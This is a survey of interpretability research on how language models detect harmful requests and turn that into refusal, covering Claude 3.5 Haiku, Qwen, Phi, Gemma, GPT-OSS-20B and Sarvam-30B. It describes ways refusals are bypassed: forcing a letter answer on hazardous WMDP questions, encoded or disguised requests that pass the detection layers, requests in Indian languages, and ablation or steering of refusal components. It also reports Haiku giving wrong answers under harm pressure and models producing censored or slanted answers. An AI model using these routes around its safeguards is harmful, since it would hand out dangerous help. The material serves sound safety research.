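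The features for this particular harmful request became strongly active only when Haiku restated the request in its own reply, reaching about 80% of their level when a user asks directly. The chance that the next word would begin a refusal was still only about 5%, and a few words later nearly every likely continuation finished the clause or sentence. Haiku then began the next sentence with "However" and declined to go further. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the delay to features that promote grammar and consistency, which push the model to finish a sentence even after it has detected that it should refuse.

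The researchers tested their explanation for the late refusal by activating a feature for the specific request earlier, just after Haiku had written the key word. At ten times its later strength, this feature activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse at once. Activating only features for the dangerous topic raised the probability of refusal to about 6% and never made it the most likely outcome. So Haiku had not yet combined the topic with what the user wanted done.

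Assessment can therefore follow action. Detecting harm still led to a refusal here, but the model detected it from its own words, after it had written part of the answer. It then kept complying until the end of the sentence despite a high harm signal, a naturally occurring case of harm detection without immediate refusal.

The pull toward consistency also affects refusals. In *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe a case in which Haiku began refusing a harmless question and then called the question harmful.

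The attribution graphs couldn't explain why the sentence boundary mattered so much. When the researchers suppressed the features for a new sentence but held the model's attention fixed, Haiku mostly refused directly, without the "However". When they let attention change too, Haiku kept complying. An important part of the mechanism therefore depended on attention, which these graphs treated as fixed.

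### How features steer an attention head

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. At each token, an attention head gives every available position a score and copies most from the positions that score highest. The score combines a query, which the head computes from the current position, with a key, which it computes from the position it might read. Suppose features $f_i$ are active at the current position with strengths $a_i$, and features $g_j$ at the other position with strengths $b_j$. Then the score is

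$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,\big(f_i^\top W g_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms},$$

where the matrix $W$ belongs to the head. Each term in the sum is an interaction between one query feature and one key feature. A positive term draws the head toward a position, and a negative term pushes it away. Because each term is a product, it vanishes if either feature is off.

On an ordinary multiple-choice question, some of Haiku's attention heads combine a query feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" with a key feature for "correct answer". These features interact positively, so the answer-selection heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. Kamath and colleagues checked this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one, which changed Haiku's answer.

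### Harm pressure and its three explanations

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied this method to a case in which Haiku withholds an answer without refusing. They wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They call this effect harm pressure.

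That is about what guessing would give, so it doesn't settle whether the model is deliberately withholding the answer. With only two options, always picking the wrong one would reveal the right one, so an assistant trying to reveal nothing would also appear to guess. Goel and colleagues therefore had to look inside the model, and they considered three explanations.

One possibility is that the harmful purpose changes which answer the model represents as true. To test this, researchers added up the activity of the "correct answer" feature over each option. The total for the right option fell when the purpose was harmful, but it was still higher than the total for the wrong option in 93% of cases. Haiku answered about half the questions wrong, so in most of those it still had a signal favoring the right answer.

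The forum post *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives a reason not to rely too heavily on Haiku's correct-answer feature. If the options come before the question, a model can't mark the correct one as it reads them, because it doesn't yet know what the question is. In three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a question set, the models scored above 90% whether the options came first or last, and nearly the same attention heads contributed most in both orders. These models must have another way to choose, at least when the options come first. However, the post covers only Llama 3, and steering the feature does change Haiku's answers. The feature is still a fair sign of what Haiku represents as true, but there may be other signs.

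Under harm pressure, the answer-selection heads attended similarly to the two options, often slightly more to the wrong one, so the interference had already happened by the time these heads moved information forward. This is evidence against a second explanation, that the heads still pick out the right option and a later component flips the choice, because the heads would then have kept attending more to the right option.

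That left the third explanation, that refusal features disturb the heads themselves. One such feature was consistently active under harm pressure. Across a broad collection of text, it activates when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the team named it "refuse and redirect".

The "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with harm-detection features, which respond to harmful phrases, but its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. Goel and colleagues compared the refusal and harm-detection pair with 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer-selection head, and its interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. In effect, when the model is in a refusing state, the head attends less to harmful text, which often includes the correct answer to a question with a harmful purpose.

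### Why one feature restores the answers

When the team steered the "refuse and redirect" feature downward, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They got the same result when they changed the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, and attention moved back to the right option. This narrower test shows that the feature causes wrong answers by changing attention, whereas steering it everywhere could also have worked by affecting the output directly.

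Steering harm detection was less reliable. Lowering the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't consistently restore the answer. Raising it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%, but only when the researchers steered more layers and started earlier.

Both results could come from the same mechanism, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the usual preference for correct answers adds 3 to the head's score for the right option and 1 for the wrong one. Harm detection has a total strength of 4 across several features on the right option, and 1.5 on the wrong one. When "refuse and redirect" is on, the head subtracts each option's harm strength from its score.

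| What researchers do | Right option | Wrong option | Head favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the plain question | 3 | 1 | Right |
| State a harmful purpose | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Wrong |
| Also turn off "refuse and redirect" | 3 | 1 | Right |
| Instead lower one harm feature on the right option by 0.4 | 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Wrong |
| Instead raise harm on the wrong option by 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 | Right |

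Turning off "refuse and redirect" cancels every subtraction. Lowering one harm feature removes only that feature's share, and the others may still be enough to push the head away. One explanation Goel and colleagues offer for this asymmetry is that harm assessment may be spread over many features and layers, while the response can be concentrated in a single feature. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with activity that their feature dictionary doesn't capture, so that activity may include some of the assessment.

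The 81% result is more informative about whether an assessment controls the action. The intervention changes how harmful an option seems without acting directly on the refusal feature, and the answer changes accordingly. The result doesn't show what activates "refuse and redirect". Goel and colleagues suggest that the harm assessment builds up over many layers and then feeds this feature, which would complete a chain from assessment to response, but they tested only the later part of that chain.

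The mechanism also doesn't require a plan to mislead. A distributed assessment marks certain words as harmful, a compact response mechanism turns attention away from them, and the model often gives the wrong letter as a result. A deliberate strategy would involve a further step, such as representing the wrong option as the one to give. A plan could still be present in activity that the analysis didn't capture, and Anthropic has since developed ways to read out concepts that a model doesn't put into words.

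The same refusal feature may also contribute when Haiku withholds help in other ways. On the answer-selection heads, it also interacts negatively with a feature for a user listing medical symptoms, a case where Haiku usually declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor. The team saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Haiku offered a template for a legitimate one. These findings are preliminary because they come from a search for related features, and the steering results apply only to the multiple-choice questions.

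The base model, which is Haiku before assistant training, scored 100% on the questions with the harmful statements included, so harm pressure doesn't affect it. Later training must therefore have produced the behavior. Goel and colleagues leave open whether that training created a new mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

This experiment comes slightly closer to the rule test than comparisons of harmful and harmless requests do, because the question and its options stay the same while the stated purpose changes. Haiku is therefore not reacting to the question's topic alone. It may still be reacting to alarming words in the added statement, which researchers could test by describing a harmless purpose in similar words. The experiment also has no explicit rule for researchers to reverse. Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results that a colleague shares for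 a few minutes at a lab meeting.

### Hazardous questions in multiple-choice form

In the harm-pressure experiment, a refusal feature was active even though Haiku had to answer with a letter. With other models and questions, requiring a letter seems to keep refusal from starting. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a public set of 3,668 four-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They also made open versions of the questions by removing the options and rewording where necessary, then sampled ten answers to each from Llama and eight from Qwen.

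Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen about 1%. In multiple-choice form, both models almost always chose an answer, even on questions they usually refused in open form. They were about as accurate on those questions as on the ones they never refused, so they still had the knowledge when they refused the open versions.

The researchers used a tuned lens, which estimates the model's next token from its activity at each layer. They tracked the word "I" as a sign of refusal, since it opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals to open questions and 1.7% of its other replies. On open questions that Llama tends to refuse, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25. When the questions were multiple choice, it stayed near zero at every layer, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. Qwen showed the same contrast, with the letter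 appearing at layers 22 to 25.

The activity was also less similar to the refusal direction when the questions were multiple-choice. At layer 11 in Llama, its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model mostly refused, but about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Cosine similarity can also fall when a vector gains unrelated content, such as information about the answer format, so the threefold gap may overstate how much of the refusal signal is missing.

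Epifantsev and colleagues argue that a fast route to the answer letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. They tested this by ablating the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, the letter was harder to suppress, and refusal didn't return.

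The ablation is weaker evidence for suppression than it looks. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when the letter's probability falls, the probability of other tokens must rise, and "I" could gain simply because it is the next most likely token. Removing random heads doesn't rule this out, because it left the letter's probability intact. The ablated heads are also too late, in roughly layers 24 to 31, to explain why the multiple-choice prompts already looked different at layer 11, so something must keep refusal from building before the letter becomes the most likely token.

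A separate experiment points to the instruction to reply with only a letter. The researchers gave Llama questions it usually refused when they were open-ended, this time with four answer options, and varied the instructions. When the instructions didn't ask for only a letter, the probability of "I" was still about 0.5. With a sentence describing the task as multiple choice, it was between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message, and three different wordings had much the same effect.

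The hazard in the question stays the same, so the trigger is the instruction about format. A model's refusal can therefore depend on a part of the prompt that has no bearing on whether the request is allowed. Epifantsev and colleagues didn't track a harm signal separately from the refusal direction, so the instruction could be stopping either the assessment itself or only the step from assessment to refusal.

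## Where detection becomes refusal inside open models

To tell whether something blocks a model's assessment or only the step from assessment to refusal, researchers need to know which components carry out that step. In open models, they can look for these components by removing or swapping any part of the network and seeing what changes.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched three open models for the attention heads that turn detected content into a refusal: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Frank calls this step policy routing, where "policy" means a learned way of responding, such as refusing or giving a slanted answer. None of the experiments changes a stated rule. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, weakens several claims made in earlier versions.

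### Political censorship as a test case

For Qwen3-8B, Frank used questions that are politically sensitive in China. Each has a control question with the same structure but a different subject. For example, the control for a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 is the same question about the Berlin Wall.

Censorship is a convenient test case because models respond to the same sensitive question in very different ways. Among human-reviewed answers in Chinese, 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's were propaganda, while 88% of those from GLM-4-9B, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, were accurate. Yet a probe could pick out the sensitive questions in both models.

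A companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), shows how easily such a probe can mislead. With 48 prompts and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a probe separated its training prompts perfectly even after Frank shuffled the labels. For a meaningful test, Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and used them to classify questions about a sixth. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, while those trained on true labels scored 99% in Qwen2.5-7B and 95% in GLM-4-9B. Both models therefore represent political sensitivity in general, so detection doesn't explain why one slants its answers and the other mostly doesn't.

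### Three ways to rank the heads

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads. Frank narrowed them down with three methods, which disagree about which heads matter.

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's addition to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, by itself, favors refusal words over the first word of the control's answer. Heads near the output rank highest on this measure. Head 17 in layer 17, which Frank eventually identified as the gate, ranked 149th on a first set of 24 question pairs and 292nd on a larger set of 120.

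The other two methods change a head's activity and measure the effect on a longer stretch of text. Let $S(p)$ be the model's average surprise, per token, at the control's answer when that answer follows prompt $p$. Surprise is the negative logarithm of probability, so it is high for unlikely text. The model finds its own answer about the Berlin Wall much more surprising after the Tiananmen question than after the Berlin Wall question, and the difference is the gap

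$$G = S(\text{sensitive}) - S(\text{control}).$$

In a directional intervention, Frank weakened the part of a head's activity that lies along a detection direction and measured how much the gap shrank. Heads in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects. Weakening head 7 in layer 22 shrank the gap the most, by 8.8%, while the gate ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

The third method is a swap test, which Frank ran only on the ten heads that scored highest on the second. It gives two numbers for each head:

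$$\text{necessity} = \frac{S(\text{sensitive}) - S(\text{sensitive, head from control})}{G}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{S(\text{control, head from sensitive}) - S(\text{control})}{G}$$

The gate's necessity was 1.1% and its sufficiency 0.3%, the strongest combination among the ten. Frank treats a head that scores on both measures as a possible trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier.

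Attribution can miss a trigger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a gate adds 0.1 to a refusal score directly and also raises the contribution of each of ten later heads from 0.9 to 1. Attribution assigns the gate 0.1, a tenth of what it assigns each later head. But removing the gate lowers the score by 1.1 (0.1 directly and 0.1 through each of the ten heads), while removing any one later head lowers it by 1.

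Directional interventions capture such indirect effects, but only for the part of a head's activity that lies along the chosen direction. A swap replaces everything in the head that differs between the two prompts, so it can also capture differences unrelated to refusal.

### From detection to amplifiers in Qwen3-8B

Together, the methods suggest a sequence. The detection signal forms in layers 15 and 16. In layer 17, the gate attends mostly to the sensitive word if there is one, and to punctuation in the control questions. The gate then influences amplifier heads in layers 22 and 23, which strengthen the push toward refusal and attend mainly to formatting and position tokens. When Frank converted each layer's activity into next-word probabilities, refusal words first appeared at layer 24.

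To check that the later amplifier heads depend on the gate, Frank removed the gate and measured their direct contributions to refusal again. Five of the six heads tested in Qwen contributed less, as did three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. The losses were partial, so the amplifiers must also have other inputs. Multilayer perceptrons supplied about 23% of the direct push toward refusal in Qwen, and Frank has not yet traced what they respond to.

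The gate itself contributes less than 1% of that push. This is consistent with a trigger, but a head that contributes so little and has a necessity of 1.1% could also be unimportant. The effect is at least consistent, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of signs across the question pairs produced a combined score as high.

That test shows that the swap has a real effect, but not that the effect concerns censorship. Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen, so most of the gap can't be the difference between refusing and answering. Any model, censored or not, would also give a low probability to an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen Square. A head that only carried the question's subject forward would therefore show some necessity and sufficiency too, and it would attend to the word that names the subject.

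Harmful requests give a cleaner test of behavior, because Phi-4-mini reliably refuses them. Human raters, who didn't know which heads Frank had removed, judged 33 replies in each condition:

| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

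Removing the gate had almost no effect on the replies. Refusal collapsed only when Frank removed heads in several layers at once, and which heads were removed mattered more than how many. In Gemma, even removing heads broadly across layers changed only one reply in 30.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than an earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* makes. That abstract, which the machine learning conference ICML still lists, calls the gate causally necessary. The October version describes the gate as an upstream trigger that can't produce a refusal by itself. Even "trigger" may be too strong for actual replies, since Phi kept refusing without the gate.

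Swapping the activity of a whole group of detection heads has a much larger effect. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped this activity between harmful and neutral prompts in six models and measured how much the refusal heads then contributed. In five of the models, putting the neutral activity into the harmful run removed 20% to 35% of the difference between the two runs. Putting the harmful activity into the neutral run created 39% to 71% of that difference.

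Because the swap leaves everything upstream unchanged, this result rules out the detection and refusal heads working purely in parallel in those five models. But the chain is incomplete, since at least 65% of the refusal heads' extra activity remained without the detection heads' input. As in the Olmo 3 steering results, adding detection is more effective at starting a refusal than removing it is at preventing one.

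### What happens in larger models

The earlier abstract reports the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in twelve models from six labs, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The October version limits the full analysis to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In the other nine, Frank screened for candidate heads but didn't test whether later heads depend on them.

Frank compares four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger version from the same generation. The table gives the largest effect of intervening on any single head, measured as the change in surprise in nats (natural-log units) per token. It also gives the depth of the best swap candidate as a share of the network's layers.

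| Models | Largest single-head effect | Depth of best swap candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 | 50% and 90% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 and 0.083 | 33% and 79% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 | 47% and 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 | 89% and 99% |

In every comparison, the single-head effect is smaller in the larger model, by up to 58 times according to the earlier abstract. The effect of swaps shrinks less, with a necessity of 1.3% in the 72-billion-parameter model and 2.4% in its smaller relative. A researcher who tested a large model only by intervening on one head at a time might wrongly conclude that no head matters.

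Size may not be the whole reason, though. Llama-3.3-70B has a single-head effect of 0.382, about ten times that of Llama-3.2-3B. Frank doesn't count the two models as a pair because they come from different generations.

The depths of the candidate heads are a bigger problem for the idea that all twelve models share one mechanism. In Qwen2.5-72B, the best candidate is in the last layer, so it isn't a gate in the sense Frank uses for Qwen3-8B, because there are no later heads for it to trigger. The best candidate can also change with the choice of prompts. In a small Llama model, it moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of question pairs from 16 to 120.

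### Turning the detection signal up and down

Frank found a much stronger effect on behavior by steering with the detection direction itself, which is the average difference between sensitive and control questions at the detection layer. As Frank subtracted more of it from Qwen3-8B, refusals on the eight Tiananmen questions fell steadily from 100% to zero.

The replies also seemed to pass through an intermediate stage. Without steering, the model says it can't provide information on the topic. With moderate steering it can become evasive, and with strong steering it describes what happened in 1989. The earlier abstract describes this progression as continuous control of the response. The October version treats the intermediate stage as exploratory because three language models, acting as judges, assigned the labels for it. People checked a sample of the labels only for whether a reply was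 a refusal, and on that simpler question the judges' labels for Qwen were about 97% accurate.

Adding the direction to control questions had the opposite effect, but the result varied by topic. At high strength, the model refused 75% of the control questions for Xinjiang and half of those for China's internet restrictions. It never refused the control questions for Hong Kong at any strength, and gave slanted answers instead. These percentages are rough because each topic had only eight questions. Still, a single threshold on one signal can't explain why strong steering leads to refusal on one topic and a slanted answer on another.

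These results pass the control test because changing the detection signal changes what the model does. The direction is also unlikely to be a mislabeled refusal direction, because Qwen3-8B answers most of the sensitive questions.

It is less certain how far this applies to harmful requests. In the companion study, Frank compared the political direction with a direction for harmful requests. The two were nearly perpendicular in models from three labs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05, but almost the same in models from a fourth, at 0.93. A model can evidently use quite separate signals for political and harmful content.

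Refusal rates may also be the wrong measure of censorship. In a small screening test across Qwen generations, political refusals rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 to 33% in Qwen3, then fell to zero in Qwen3.5, while the slant of the answers reached the top of the judges' scale. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the newest models had stopped censoring.

### When recognition comes too late

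The gate can use only information that the network has computed by the time it reaches the gate's layer. Frank tested this limit with disguised requests that a model has to decipher before it can recognize their content.

In Phi-4-mini, the detection signal for the disguised requests looked like that of harmless prompts at the gate's layer. It rose above the harmless level only in deeper layers. The gate's necessity, measured by swapping its activity, also fell by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and by 70% in Qwen. The models mostly treated the request as a puzzle and did not refuse.

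This is stronger evidence than order alone, because Frank changed the timing and the refusals disappeared. That is expected if the gate sits at a fixed depth, since a request that the network recognizes only in layer 24 has already passed a gate in layer 13. The recognition can still have an effect at a later token, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku detected a disguised request in its own reply.

The models may never have worked out what the disguised request meant, and the late signal could come from decoding it. According to the earlier abstract, any encoding that gets past the detection layers defeats the policy, even if deeper layers recover the content. The October version limits the finding to one kind of disguise and leaves open whether deeper layers recover any of the content.

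Frank also tried to restore refusals by inserting the gate's activity from the undisguised version of each request. In Phi, an automated check labeled 58 of 120 replies as refusals, compared with none before. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but if they are correct, they are the paper's best evidence that a single head can cause a refusal. The same procedure restored no refusals in Qwen.

### Early detection and late commitment in GPT-OSS-20B

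Some large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small multilayer perceptrons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Detection and refusal could therefore depend on different experts. *SAFEx* sorts the experts that matter most for safety into two groups, one of which specializes in detecting harmful content.

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) followed the decision to refuse through the 24 layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open mixture-of-experts model. A probe could tell harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the decision to refuse didn't consolidate until about layer 20. The researchers call this 13-layer delay the "knowing-acting gap."

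"Knowing" may be too strong a word for layer 7, because a probe that is right 91% of the time could be relying on alarming words, as the probes that Mishra and colleagues trained on the instruction token seem to have done. The model may also decide before layer 20. Steering worked best between layers 12 and 17, where it could both suppress and cause refusals. It was less effective in later layers and did nothing in the final one, so the response is apparently still open in the middle layers and mostly settled by layer 20.

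COAI Research also found features that are active only on harmful prompts. Removing them eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts, even at high strength, did not make the model refuse.

This is nearly the reverse of the result in *From Detection to Refusal*, where detection caused refusal more effectively than removing it prevented refusal. One possible explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B refuses only when these features are active together with something else, such as a sign that the user wants help with the harmful thing. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise had to detect the specific request, not just the dangerous topic, before it refused. Another possible explanation is that the artificial feature values didn't resemble anything the later layers normally receive.

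In either case, the harm features are different from the refusal signal. The researchers could cause refusals by steering along a single direction in the residual stream, but not by switching on the harm features. GPT-OSS-20B therefore passes the separation test. It also comes close to passing the control test in one direction, because removing the assessment removes the refusal.

The standard chat formatting made steering much less effective, so layer-by-layer results obtained without that formatting may overstate how easy refusal is to control in a deployed assistant.

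### Detection without reliable refusal in Sarvam-30B

A model can detect harm in several languages but refuse reliably in only one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* studies Sarvam-30B, a multilingual mixture-of-experts reasoning model from Sarvam AI. It has 19 layers, most with 128 experts, and the router picks six experts per token. The model's harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, and it often answers harmful requests in Indian languages that it would refuse in English.

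To find out why, the researchers compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A probe could identify a prompt's language almost perfectly in layer 1, but only 40% of the time in layer 11 (chance is 17%). By the last layer, its accuracy was back to 96%. So the model represents content in a form that depends less on language in the middle of the network. The harm directions for different languages are also nearly the same there, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

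The paper concludes that the gap in refusals isn't a failure to detect harm. That is mostly convincing, but detection is weaker in the Indian languages than in English. At layer 11, the vector separating harmful from harmless prompts has a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and probes are about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. A weaker harm signal could explain some of the missing refusals.

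The languages differ more in later layers. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer, about what chance would give. So a signal common to all the languages passes to nearly separate sets of experts, and the set for one language could fail without affecting the others. This is a correlation, and the researchers offer it as a candidate explanation.

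Steering shows that the shared signal can still produce refusals, but only if it is sustained. When the researchers added the harm direction just once, the effect faded. When they added it at every token the model generated, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, along with 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size changed only about 13% of the harmful cases.

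The repeated steering worked well between layers 5 and 10 and much less well after layer 12. That again points to the middle of the network, but the step from detection to refusal also extends over many tokens. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the steering also affects the reasoning. The harm signal may lead to a refusal by changing that reasoning.

In Sarvam-30B's last layer, the experts push toward refusal while the attention heads push against it. Halving that layer's attention output turned 54% of the harmful requests the model had wrongly answered into refusals. It caused only one new refusal among 35 harmless requests and little loss of fluency. Doubling the experts' output instead degraded the text. So many harmful requests that the model answers already trigger some push toward refusal, which the attention heads cancel.

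The researchers found a similar late arrangement in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It also complies with harmful requests more often in Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%). They tested it without written reasoning, so the finding that refusal builds up over many tokens comes only from Sarvam-30B.

### Whether the step has one location

The studies of Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Sarvam-30B each identify a point where detection is readable, a range of layers where interventions matter and a later point where refusal takes over. They measure these differently, so the layers are only roughly comparable.

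| Model | Detection readable | Components or layers with influence | Refusal takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | 15–16 | Gate at 17, amplifiers at 22–23 | From 24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 24 layers | By 7 | Steering strongest at 12–17 | About 20 |
| Sarvam-30B, 19 layers | About 9–11 | Repeated steering strongest at 5–10 | 18, over many tokens |

All three models detect harm well before they produce the words of a refusal, and many components between those two points help produce the refusal. In Olmo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the most important attention head supplied 12% of the attention heads' total contribution to the refusal signal. The top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Multilayer perceptrons contributed another large part of the signal. None of the top ten heads simply copied the harm signal forward.

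Reblitz-Richardson also looked for the layer at which a refusal is settled, by swapping activity between harmful requests and matched harmless ones at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content consistently weakened the refusal signal in swaps below layer 15. By layer 16 it no longer did, although adding harmful content to a harmless request still strengthened the signal. In Olmo 3, removing harmful content still affected the signal at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal. The decision to refuse may therefore be settled at an earlier layer than the decision to answer.

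A refusal can also have parts that form at different layers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two components of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B. Removing one had a measurable effect from layer 9 onward, and removing the other had one only from layer 20. At layer 31, removing the later component also changed the wording, from statements that the assistant can't help to warnings that the request is dangerous. Some of the late activity that researchers attribute to the decision to refuse may therefore reflect how the refusal is phrased.

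Later layers can still change the outcome. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines models that save computation by skipping layers on some inputs. A probe at layer 16 ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 95% of the time. Yet in six cases, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance, and in one case, running a skipped layer turned harmful compliance into a refusal. Skipping a layer removes everything it does, so these few cases don't show that the layer contained the decision.

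The parts involved also depend on the network's design. Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) could still detect harmful prompts from the model's internals, mainly from the quantity that sets how much each new token changes that state. This held on prompts matched for wording, where a probe limited to surface features performed close to chance.

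In these models, the step usually happens somewhere in the middle layers, but not at a single location. Researchers can often find layers where changing the assessment changes the response, but they rarely find one component whose removal stops refusals. In a model that reasons before it answers, part of the step also happens in the reasoning text.

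## Written policy reasoning and the decision to refuse

A model that writes out its reasoning can decode a disguised request before deciding whether to comply, which may avoid the late recognition that Frank found. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example from o1, an early reasoning model. A user encoded a request for a way to take payments that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, wrote "Let's check the policy", and concluded that the user wanted help evading the police. It then refused.

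### Teaching a model to recall a policy

Deliberative alignment is the training method that produced this behavior. In earlier methods, developers used written safety rules only to label or rank answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI instead trained o1 on reasoning that discusses the rules themselves, in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
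2. Give it safety-related prompts along with the part of the policy that covers each one, and collect the reasoning and answers it writes. A scoring model that has the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The reasoning still refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce it.
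4. Train the model further with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the same scoring model.

No person has to write the reasoning or the answers. To see what the result might look like, suppose the rule about customer records came from this kind of training and not from the company's instructions. When the employee asks the assistant to email the spreadsheet, its chain of thought could run as follows (this trace is invented):

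> The user wants me to email the March client list to a supplier. Under the customer data policy, records that identify customers must not leave the company. The file has names and phone numbers, so it identifies customers. The supplier's address is at another company. The user says it's urgent, but the policy has no exception for urgency. So this is disallowed. I should decline and offer a version without names.

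Fine-tuning teaches the model to write both the policy reasoning and the refusal that follows, so the refusal might not depend on the reasoning, even though the written text looks like a complete policy check.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, an earlier model, and also refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because o1 was also better at reasoning in general.

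### What the training leaves in place

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried a version of this method on open models. Seven reasoning models (the teachers) wrote the policy reasoning, and six chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the students) trained on it. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students weren't reliably safer. Small teachers also lowered students' scores on general tests. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

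The students also behaved inconsistently. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too, so a student can learn to write out safety reasoning and still comply with a harmful request.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its base model (the same chat model before safety training) to find out where the unsafe answers came from. They ran each prompt and response through both models and measured the cosine similarity of their activation vectors at the last token. Similarity was higher for unsafe responses, which means the training had changed the network's activity less on those responses. They conclude that the students retain unsafe behavior from the base model. They then used similarity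 as a filter, generating eight responses and keeping the one with the lowest similarity at layer 12. Averaged over all teacher-student pairs, this reduced successful attacks on three standard tests by 28% to 35%. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22% to 48%. The filter had almost no effect on ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the inconsistency may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason.

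The evidence linking the unsafe answers to the base model is weaker than the filter's success suggests. Training added the refusals with policy reasoning, so they would differ most from the base model's activity even if the unsafe answers had another cause. The filter might just favor refusals, in which case it would also favor refusing harmless requests, and the study's tests of math and general knowledge can't detect that. However, the sampling result doesn't depend on this measure. Given the same prompt, the same student can reason its way to a refusal or an unsafe answer, so the training seems to have added a new response without removing the old one.

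Training on written reasons also changes how a model refuses internally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) fine-tuned three base models on the same requests, either with plain answers or with answers preceded by safety reasoning. They also trained a version with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain answers and preference optimization were closer to each other than either was to the direction from safety reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the direction from safety reasoning also grew gradually across the layers, while the other two peaked around the middle or later.

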